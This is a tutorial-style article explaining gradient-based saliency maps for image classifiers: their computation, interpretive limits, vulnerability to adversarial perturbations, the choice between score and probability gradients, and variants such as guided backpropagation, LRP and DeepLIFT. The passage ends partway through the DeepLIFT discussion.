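# Gradient-Based Saliency Maps and Their Sensitivity to Adversarial Attacks

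## What a saliency map claims to show

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to a single output of a neural network. Software usually draws the map as a heat map, with the brightest areas where the output reacts most strongly. In a gradient-based map, each pixel's score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to deep image classifiers, and many later methods use the same approach. However, a change to the image too small for a person to see can rearrange the map without changing the network's answer.

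In vision research and image compression, the term "saliency map" also refers to a prediction of where people will look, which researchers can check by recording viewers' eye movements. A network's saliency map doesn't predict where people will look, and no instrument can check it in a similar way. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, there is no ground truth for these explanations. Without one, most disputes about them are hard to settle.

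### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. In an ordinary 8-bit grey image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three such numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The network returns one number for each class, called the score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network of Simonyan and colleagues had 1,000 classes.

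Scores can take any size and either sign. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the two lower scores drop to 0 and −1, the first probability rises to 0.84, even though the first score is unchanged. A class's probability can therefore rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used scores when they wanted to study one class.

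The network computes scores from pixels through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and in most image networks passes the total through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards.

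The gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives, one per pixel value. For example, the two-pixel score $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has gradient $(3, -2)$, so raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and raising the second by 0.1 subtracts 0.2. This gradient is the same for every image. If the sum is then passed through a ReLU, the gradient is still $(3, -2)$ where the sum is positive, but it is $(0, 0)$ where the sum is negative, because the output stays at zero when the pixels change slightly. A deep network contains many such units, so its gradient varies from image to image.

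Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input, and one backward pass yields all 150,528 derivatives. Training uses the same algorithm to determine how to adjust the parameters, whereas computing a saliency map leaves the parameters fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels.

### The question a map answers

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on a trained network's score for one class. They interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot. The ranking holds only for that image and that class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat".

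A map is therefore a poor guide to what the network does in general. In their tutorial on gradient-based methods, *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call explanations of single decisions local and explanations of the whole model global. Simonyan and colleagues used a different technique for global explanation. They kept the network fixed and generated an artificial image that scored highly for a class. This image showed the class as the network had learnt it, independent of any particular photograph.

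Even for a single image, a saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If $x_1$ is 0 (a black pixel) in the toy score above, it adds nothing to the score but still has the larger derivative of the two pixels. Readers tend to assume that bright parts of the map contributed most to the score, so they would wrongly conclude that this pixel contributed more than the other.

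A saliency map also does not show what caused the label in the world. Suppose every malignant slide in a training set came from a scanner that leaves a grey border. The network may learn to use the border, and the map may then highlight it, but the border does not cause cancer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) warn in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that users in medicine and economics often read maps causally, as if the highlighted region were the reason that the tumour is malignant. At best, the region is a reason for the network's output, and even that claim needs care when the map is based on a gradient.

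### Two ways to get a map

A model-aware method uses the network's parameters and internal activations to compute gradients, as described above. A perturbation-based method alters the input many times, for instance by covering one patch after another with grey, and records how the output changes.

A model-aware method needs access to the inside of the network, while a perturbation-based method usually needs only permission to submit images and read the results. A gradient also takes less computation, requiring one forward pass (a run from image to output) and one backward pass, while covering each patch of a 14 by 14 grid in turn requires 196 forward passes, plus one for the untouched image.

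The extra passes directly measure how the output changes when a patch is removed, provided that covering it with grey is a fair substitute for removing it. Nielsen and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods do not directly measure the effect of perturbing input features, and that raw gradients are noisy enough to highlight irrelevant features.

### Small changes chosen to cause a failure

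The perturbations in those methods are meant for measurement and are often large and visible. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, kept within a small size limit and chosen to cause a particular failure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact search is hard, so they approximated it, and they found a barely visible change for every network and every sample they studied.

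The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In one comparison on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white left the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations chosen to fool the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 of that range, reduced its accuracy to zero.

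Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight has size 0.001. An attacker raises each value by 8/255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by the same amount where its weight is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00003 to the score, but together they add about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.01. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the training loss (the number that measures how wrong the network is) with respect to the pixels. This gradient is closely related to the one a saliency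 map shows. The attack moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

There are two common ways to limit the size of $\delta$, the list of changes to the pixel values. One limits the maximum change, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest entry, ignoring sign. The other limits the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For changes of 3, −4, 0 and 0 grey levels, the maximum change is 4 and the Euclidean length is 5.

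From here on, the running example is an attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 grey levels, about 3% of the range. A pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A pixel at 250 can rise only to 255, because an attack has to clip its values to the legal range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

A limit on Euclidean length allows large changes to a few values, while a limit on the maximum change does not. If all 150,528 values move by 8 levels, the Euclidean length of the change is about 3,104 levels. An attacker limited only by that length could instead turn 148 values from black to white, and a viewer might well notice the speck. Ghorbani and colleagues chose to limit the maximum change because it tightly controls how far any one input value can move.

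Eight levels is a moderate limit. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a perturbation of a single level. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with limits from 2 to 32 levels. Any such limit is only a proxy for invisibility, because a change of 8 levels may be more visible on a flat grey wall than on gravel.

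### Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the map

A prediction attack changes the predicted class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

A map attack changes the saliency map without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced the idea and wrote it as an optimisation problem: find the $\delta$ within the size limit that makes the map of $x + \delta$ as different as possible from the map of $x$, while keeping the prediction the same. They call the interpretation of an image fragile if such a perturbation can substantially change its map.

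They illustrate the danger with a case from pathology. A network classifies a tissue image as malignant, and the saliency map highlights one section of it. A clinician might examine that section more closely, treat it, or look for similar features in other patients. Given a second image that people can't distinguish from the first, the network again predicts "malignant", but the map highlights a quite different section. If the map guides the site of a biopsy, anyone who can slightly alter the image file can change that site. Such tampering would be hard to catch because the predicted label stays the same. The case is an illustration, and their experiments used everyday photographs, but it involves an ordinary use of a saliency map.

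Nielsen and colleagues argue that a saliency map should hardly change under a small perturbation that leaves the decision alone, but should change significantly under a prediction attack. The second requirement is reasonable because a network that has switched from "panda" to something else is presumably reacting to different things, and an unchanged map would not reflect the switch.

### Robustness and faithfulness

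A saliency map's robustness is how little it changes when the input changes slightly, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. A map can have either property without the other. A program that ignores the network and always highlights the centre of the picture produces a perfectly robust map that is not at all faithful. Conversely, if slight changes to the input greatly change what the network's output depends on, a faithful map will also change greatly, so it won't be robust.

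Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility they found to the network rather than to the saliency method. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input. The perturbation changes that input, and the new map correctly shows the sensitivity at the new one.

This defence seems right, but it relies on a narrow sense of "depends on". Nielsen and colleagues say a map has high fidelity if it gives high scores to the features whose removal greatly reduces the network's performance. This standard can differ greatly from sensitivity. In the toy score, the black pixel is the more important of the two by sensitivity but has no importance by removal, if removing a pixel means painting it black. The clinician in the pathology case probably wants to know something closer to whether the network would still classify the image as malignant without that patch of tissue, which is a question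 about removal that a correct derivative does not necessarily answer.

Comparing a map with the object in the picture does not establish whether the map shows what the network used either. Simonyan and colleagues started a colour-based segmentation from their maps and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, without training on location labels. The winner, which did train on them, had an error of 29.9%. This is good evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on or near the object. But the test measures agreement with boxes that people drew. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

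## Computing the map in one backward pass

The computation needs a trained classifier and an image, and it runs in this order:

1. Fix the network's parameters and switch the network from training mode to evaluation mode.
2. Prepare the image exactly as in training and run it forward to get the scores.
3. Pick one output, usually the score of the predicted class.
4. Propagate the derivative of that output back through the layers to the pixels.
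5. Reduce the three derivatives of each colour pixel to one number.
6. Scale the numbers to a range of brightness and display them.

Once the user chooses an output, backpropagation determines the derivatives. The user also chooses how to handle colour and display the map, and each of these three choices can change which pixels look important.

### From a linear score to a deep one

Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by starting with a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values:

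$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as one long list, $w_c$ holds one weight per value, and $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to $I$ is $w_c$, and the size of each weight can serve as the importance of the corresponding pixel.

A deep network's score has no such fixed weights. Near a given image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a weighted sum:

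$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights are now the derivatives of the score at $I_0$, and the map uses them as if they were the weights of a linear model. This is reasonable only to the extent that the approximation holds, which can't be determined from the expansion.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines the saliency map as the gradient of the predicted class's score. It describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but the derivation shows only that the score is sensitive to that pixel.

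### The backward rules

The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the chosen output and works towards the image. At each layer, it converts the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's results into derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs. Simonyan and colleagues gave the rules for the three kinds of layer that make up most of an image network.

A convolution slides one small set of weights, called a filter, across its input. Take a row of pixels and a filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, so that $y_i = a x_{i-1} + b x_i + c x_{i+1}$. The pixel $x_j$ enters three of the results: $y_{j+1}$ with weight $a$, $y_j$ with weight $b$, and $y_{j-1}$ with weight $c$. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $y_i$, the derivative with respect to the pixel is

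$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = c\,g_{j-1} + b\,g_j + a\,g_{j+1}$$

This is another convolution, with the same filter in reverse order. In two dimensions the filter flips both vertically and horizontally.

A ReLU multiplies the derivative it receives by 1 if its input was positive in the forward pass and by 0 otherwise. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, four ReLUs have inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 and receive the derivatives 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from above, so they pass back 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

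Max-pooling replaces each small window of values with the largest one. In the backward pass, the whole derivative goes to the largest value's position, and the other positions get zero. If a window held 3, 7, 1 and 2 and the derivative is 0.5, the position of the 7 gets 0.5. When windows overlap, a value that was the largest in two of them gets the sum of their derivatives.

These rules closely resemble an older technique from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which projected the activity of inner units back to the pixels using flipped filters and "switches" that recorded the location of each maximum. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that the technique differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, a difference the next section discusses.

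The ReLU has a corner at zero and no derivative there, so software has to pick a value, usually 0. With this convention, backpropagation returns the true gradient at almost every input. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that deciding whether a ReLU program lacks a derivative at a given input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

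### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an image of four grey pixels in a row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a network with two ReLU units and one score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_3 + x_4), \qquad S = h_1 + h_2$$

Pixel values are never negative, so $h_2$ equals $x_3 + x_4$. When the left pair has the larger sum, $h_1$ is the difference between the two sums, and $S$ is $x_1 + x_2$. Otherwise $h_1$ is zero and $S$ is $x_3 + x_4$. The score is therefore the larger of the two sums.

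For the image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50), the forward pass gives $h_1 = 0.01$, $h_2 = 1.00$ and $S = 1.01$. The backward pass starts with 1 at $S$. Because $S$ simply adds $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of them receives a derivative of 1, and because both ReLUs had positive inputs, both let it through. Multiplying by each unit's weights and adding the results gives the input gradient:

$$(1, 1, -1, -1) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 0)$$

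The map marks the left pair and gives the right pair zero. The right pair feeds both units, but raising $x_3$ or $x_4$ lowers $h_1$ by exactly as much as it raises $h_2$. The map doesn't show that the two pairs are almost equally bright.

The Taylor expansion at this image is $S \approx x_1 + x_2$, which is exact as long as the left pair stays brighter. The margin is 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels out of 255. A later section covers perturbations that eliminate this margin.

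### What the gradient costs

The direct way to estimate a derivative, called a finite difference, is to change one pixel value slightly, run the network again and divide the change in the score by the change in the value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this method takes 150,529 forward passes, one for each value and one for the unchanged image.

Backpropagation avoids this because the routes from the pixels to the score share most of their length. In the four-pixel network, it computes the derivative of $S$ with respect to $h_1$ once and reuses the result for all four pixels. In a deep network, it shares nearly all of the work this way.

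Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, surveyed the general technique of which backpropagation is a special case. They report that a full gradient takes less than 6 times as much computation as the function itself, and typically 2 to 3 times as much, for any number of inputs. When they timed the technique on a formula from thermodynamics, the gradient took 2.16 times as long as the formula with 8 variables and 1.96 times as long with 50. Finite differences took 6.9 times as long with 8 variables and 28.6 times as long with 50.

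The classical guarantee of this kind covers only smooth functions, which excludes ReLU and max-pooling. Counting every arithmetic operation as one unit, Bolte and colleagues showed that backpropagation through a ReLU program takes at most 5 times as much computation as running the program, and that the same bound holds with max-pooling.

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, finite differences need about 25 minutes to compute one map, while backpropagation needs at most 50 milliseconds, assuming running time is proportional to the number of operations.

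The backward pass is fast but requires extra memory to record which ReLUs were active and which value was largest in each max-pooling window. According to Baydin and colleagues, storage grows in the worst case in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. One backward pass covers every pixel but only one output, so separate maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes take 1,000 backward passes.

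### Which output to differentiate

Nielsen and colleagues allow the output to be either a score or a probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the score to exclude the influence of other classes. They gave this reason for the artificial images they generated by optimisation, where using the probability also produced less distinct results. The reason applies only partly to saliency maps, because computing one involves no optimisation. The derivative of a probability does depend on the other classes, but someone who asks why the network chose "dog" over "cat" may want to include them.

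The table compares the gradients that Lerma and Lucas (2023) worked out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The sums in the formulas run over all classes $j$.

| Output | Gradient | If the same function $g$ is added to all scores | If $P_c$ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $S_c$ | $\nabla S_c$ | changes by $\nabla g$ | keeps its size |
| Probability $P_c$ | $P_c\left(\nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j\right)$ | stays the same | shrinks towards zero |
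| Log-probability $\log P_c$ | $\nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$ | stays the same | shrinks towards zero |

The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $P_c$, which is the same for every pixel, so the two plain gradient maps are identical after scaling for display. The choice that matters is whether to use the score or either of these two.

The score map and the probability map differ when a pixel affects several classes alike. If a patch of fur raises the scores of "greyhound" and "whippet" equally, the score map for "greyhound" highlights the fur, but the probability map largely leaves it out if these are the only likely classes, because the fur doesn't help distinguish them. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same subtraction of rival classes for Grad-CAM, a method that stops the backward pass at an inner layer and produces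 a coarser map. It describes the choice between the two outputs as still debated.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to the score. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function $g$ of the image to every score changes no probability but adds $\nabla g$ to every score gradient. Since $g$ can be any function, the score map can be made to look like anything.

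If the four-pixel network has a second class whose score is always 1, the two scores at the image above are 1.01 and 1, and the first class has a probability of about 0.5025. Adding $5x_4$ to both scores raises them to 3.51 and 3.50. This doesn't change the gap between the scores, or the probability, for any image. But the gradient of the first class's score changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 5), so the fourth pixel now has the largest value in the map. The gradient of the probability stays at about (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0).

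In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, in this way. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all 1,000 scores. Grad-CAM maps based on scores moved to the top-left corner whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps based on probabilities did not move. The addition has no effect on the loss, so further training would not remove it. Someone could publish such a model in a public repository, and users could not detect the change from its predictions. These experiments used Grad-CAM, but the arithmetic is the same for the plain gradient.

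The map correctly shows that the altered score depends on the fourth pixel, but it is a bad account of the decision, which depends only on differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret go further and conclude that individual score gradients are meaningless. They then have to explain why the maps of ordinary networks look structured when nothing in the probabilities requires it.

Their proposed answer treats the exponential of a class's score as an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical the image is of that class. On this reading, the score gradient shows which small changes would make the image more typical of "dog", and maps look sensible when this implicit density is close to the real distribution of dog photographs. To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training term that brought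 the density closer to the data, and another had a term that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy, which was much higher for the first version than for the second.

They also used each version's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input images. Maps from the better-aligned version worked better than the ordinary network's own. This fits their hypothesis, but it's awkward for anyone who wants a map to explain one particular network.

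The probability and log-probability also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding a fine ripple to the loss, which for a single class is the negative log-probability, can also change the gradient greatly. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but each derivative by up to 10. This objection is weaker than the one against scores because the ripple slightly changes the outputs, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a ripple with a wavelength of about a sixth of one grey level.

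A more practical problem is that the gradient of the probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the rival's score in the four-pixel example were −9 instead of 1, this gradient would be about 0.000045 for each pixel of the left pair. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can dominate derivatives this small. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, uses the score for this reason. Shrinking by a common factor doesn't change the pattern within one map, so the problem is worst when comparing the sizes of derivatives between images. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, the probability rounds to exactly 1 when the top score leads by about 18 or more, and this can distort the pattern too.

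The difference between two scores, such as $S_\text{dog} - S_\text{cat}$, avoids both problems. Any function added to all scores cancels, and there is no softmax to saturate. The user has to name the rival class, but that is often part of the question.

Most work still uses the plain score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes the predicted class's score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls score gradients the more common choice but uses the negative log-probability, to match the theory of training it builds on. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. The measurements are inconclusive. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two outputs,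 although scores located the relevant region better. Anyone who publishes a map should at least state which output it came from, since some networks end in a softmax and their users may be differentiating probabilities without knowing it.

### Sign, colour and display

*Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), which studies networks that find blood vessels in three-dimensional scans, keeps the sign of each derivative. A positive derivative pushes the output towards "vessel" and a negative one towards "background". Like the magnitude, the sign describes the effect of changing a point, not the point's present contribution. For example, a dark point with a negative derivative may be raising the score by being dark.

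Simonyan and colleagues kept only the gradient's magnitude. This makes sense for photographs because a black dog on snow and a white dog on asphalt can produce opposite signs along the same outline. In the backdoor benchmark, gradient methods also consistently depended on taking absolute values. Without the sign, however, the map no longer shows whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

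A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the derivative for colour channel $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Other ways of combining the three channels into one value can rank the same pixels differently. Suppose pixel A has derivatives 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 0.4 in all three.

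| Reduction | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the magnitudes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Magnitude of the sum | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A ranks higher by the first rule, the two tie by the second, and B ranks much higher by the third. Adding the channels before taking the magnitude lets those of A cancel. *GAUGE* sums magnitudes to prevent this, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages them when it computes maps at inner layers. The signed sum does, however, measure the effect of brightening the pixel equally in every colour channel. The largest magnitude is a good default for checking whether a pixel matters in any way.

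The last step is to prepare the map for display. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the common practice of taking absolute values and then normalising them. Dividing by the largest value puts every map on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also makes a map of tiny derivatives look as vivid as a map of large ones. A few extreme pixels can also darken the rest of the map. For example, if one pixel scores 10 and all the others are below 1, nearly the whole map looks black.

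Clipping fixes this by setting everything above, say, the 99th percentile to the same brightness. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels become equally bright and their order is lost. Clipping should therefore be used only for display, and any comparison of two maps should use the raw values.

### Mistakes and how to catch them

Software returns a plausible-looking map even when something has gone wrong. One common mistake is to leave the network in training mode. Many networks use dropout, which switches off units at random during training. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, dropout switched off half the units in two large layers. With dropout on, two runs on the same image give two different maps. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, so an image's map depends on the other images in the batch.

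Wrong preprocessing is harder to notice. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the mean training image, leaving values roughly between −128 and 128. An image scaled to 0–1 would be almost blank input for such a network, but it would still produce a map. Shifting the input is harmless only if the network compensates for it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit networks that computed the same function, one with pixels from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels from −1 to 0. Their plain gradient maps were identical.

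Finite differences are too slow for a whole map but ideal for checking one. Pick some twenty pixel values, including a few with large derivatives, and compare each derivative from the backward pass with the centred difference:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S(x + h e_i) - S(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the small step $h$ changes only one value. Twenty comparisons take 40 forward passes. Another test moves all the pixels at once along a random direction $v$ and compares the change in the score, divided by the step, with $\nabla S \cdot v$. This takes only two forward passes, but errors at different pixels could in principle cancel.

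A central-difference check reveals active dropout immediately, because the score changes between runs and dividing by $2h$ magnifies the change. The check will miss a preprocessing error if it uses the same faulty code as the map, because both will be wrong in the same way. To catch such errors, the forward passes should start from the raw image and use the code that makes the real predictions, and the map's derivatives must be with respect to those same raw values. A method that alters the backward rules will fail the check, because its output is no longer a derivative.

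Baydin and colleagues describe two errors that depend on the step size: a large step misses the local slope, and a small one loses the change in the score to rounding. ReLUs can also cause a mismatch when the step is too long. In the four-pixel network, raising $x_3$ by 0.001 leaves the score at 1.01, in agreement with the derivative of zero. Raising it by 0.02 makes the right pair brighter and lifts the score to 1.02, which suggests a derivative of 0.5. The backward pass is correct, but the step is too long. If a mismatch disappears with a smaller step and 64-bit arithmetic, the code is probably fine.

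### Early evidence from object localisation

Simonyan and colleagues' entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge gave the first evidence that the derivative was useful as well as correct. They expected the map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used its highest-scoring 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and its lowest-scoring 30% as samples of the background's. A segmentation algorithm then assigned every pixel to the object or the background, and they drew a bounding box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated this for each of the five most likely classes.

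The comparison with their own earlier work is perhaps more useful than the one with the winner. The new method had an error of 46.4% after training on image labels alone, while their entry from the previous year had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset, even though it had trained on object locations. Some of the remaining error didn't come from the maps, since a correct answer needed both the right label and the right box, and the network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images.

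It is less certain how much the map contributed to this success. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so the segmentation algorithm might have found many of them from colour samples taken there. Simonyan and colleagues did not report a comparison between the map and central sampling.

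## Choosing among variants of the backward pass

Most variants of the plain gradient are designed to fix one of two defects. The plain gradient's maps look noisy, and it can assign zero to a feature that the output clearly depends on. The second defect, called saturation, is easier to describe precisely because it can occur even in a network with one unit.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated saturation with the function

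$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the total brightness $x$ of a patch of pixels rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so a gradient map assigns the patch zero saliency, even though blacking out the patch would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

The derivative is correct, since making the patch slightly brighter or darker would make no difference, but it doesn't measure what the patch contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem with a requirement they named sensitivity. It compares the image with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents the absence of features. If the image and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

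### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$. For a weighted sum, this product equals the pixel's contribution to the score. In the earlier toy score $3x_1 - 2x_2$, a black first pixel gets zero instead of the largest value in the map. The multiplication adds almost no computation, and the map keeps the resolution of the image.

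Multiplying the four-pixel image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) elementwise by its gradient, (1, 1, 0, 0), gives (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0). These values add up to the score, 1.01. The same is true in any ReLU network without bias terms, because doubling every pixel value doubles the score.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient stays zero at any brightness. It also makes the map depend on how the software encodes brightness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compares two equivalent digit networks, one that receives white as 1 and another that receives it as 0. A white stroke keeps its full derivative in the first network's map but disappears from the second's.

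### Dropping negative signals

Guided backpropagation is meant to reduce noise in the saliency map. It changes only the backward rule at each ReLU, combining the plain gradient's rule with the one Zeiler and Fergus used. Suppose four ReLUs have inputs 1, 2, −1 and −2 in the forward pass and receive derivatives 0.4, −0.5, 1.1 and −0.1 from the layer above in the backward pass.

| Rule | What blocks a signal | Passed back |
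|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a negative input | 0.4, −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Zeiler and Fergus | a negative derivative | 0.4, 0, 1.1, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | either | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |

Removing the negative signals reduces cancellation during the backward pass, and the maps show crisp outlines. Nielsen and colleagues say this may reduce noise in some cases. The method takes the same amount of computation as the plain gradient.

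Guided backpropagation does not fix saturation, and it can introduce zeros that the plain gradient does not have. In the one-unit example, the derivative arriving at the ReLU is always −1, so guided backpropagation returns zero for every $x$, even at $x = 0.5$, where the plain gradient correctly returns 1.

### Passing the score down through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. In the common LRP-ε rule, unit $j$ receives

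$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, r_k$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into unit $k$ above, and $r_k$ is the share of unit $k$. One forward pass and one modified backward pass produce a map at full resolution.

In a ReLU network without added constants, the rule gives the same map as gradient times input when $\epsilon$ is close to zero. A larger $\epsilon$ absorbs some of the score wherever contributions are weak or contradict each other. In the four-pixel network, the unit $h_1$ receives +1.01 from the left pair and −1.00 from the right, which nearly cancel. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 changes the map from (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0) to about (0.25, 0.25, 0.24, 0.24).

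Another LRP rule, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. It gives $h_1$ a share of 0.01, which goes to the left pair, and $h_2$ a share of 1.00, which goes to the right pair. The map is (0.005, 0.005, 0.50, 0.50), nearly the reverse of the other maps. Yet painting the right pair black would leave the score at 1.01.

The $z^+$ map also depends on how the network is written. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x_3 + x_4 - x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$ has the same output as the four-pixel network for every image, but its $z^+$ map is (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs get identical maps, a property they call implementation invariance. The plain gradient has this property because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how the function is computed.

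DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) deals with saturation by replacing derivatives with finite differences. It runs the network on the image and, in one extra forward pass, on a reference image. It then divides the change in each unit's output between the two passes by the change in that unit's input. In the one-unit example with a reference of 0, the output changes by 1 while $x$ changes by 2. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives the patch a score of 1.

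Nielsen and colleagues describe DeepLIFT with its usual Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input. That holds for a black reference and a ReLU network without added constants, as in the four-pixel case. The one-unit network has a constant inside its ReLU, so DeepLIFT gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

DeepLIFT is not implementation-invariant either. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two formulas for the same function of two inputs:

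$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2))$$

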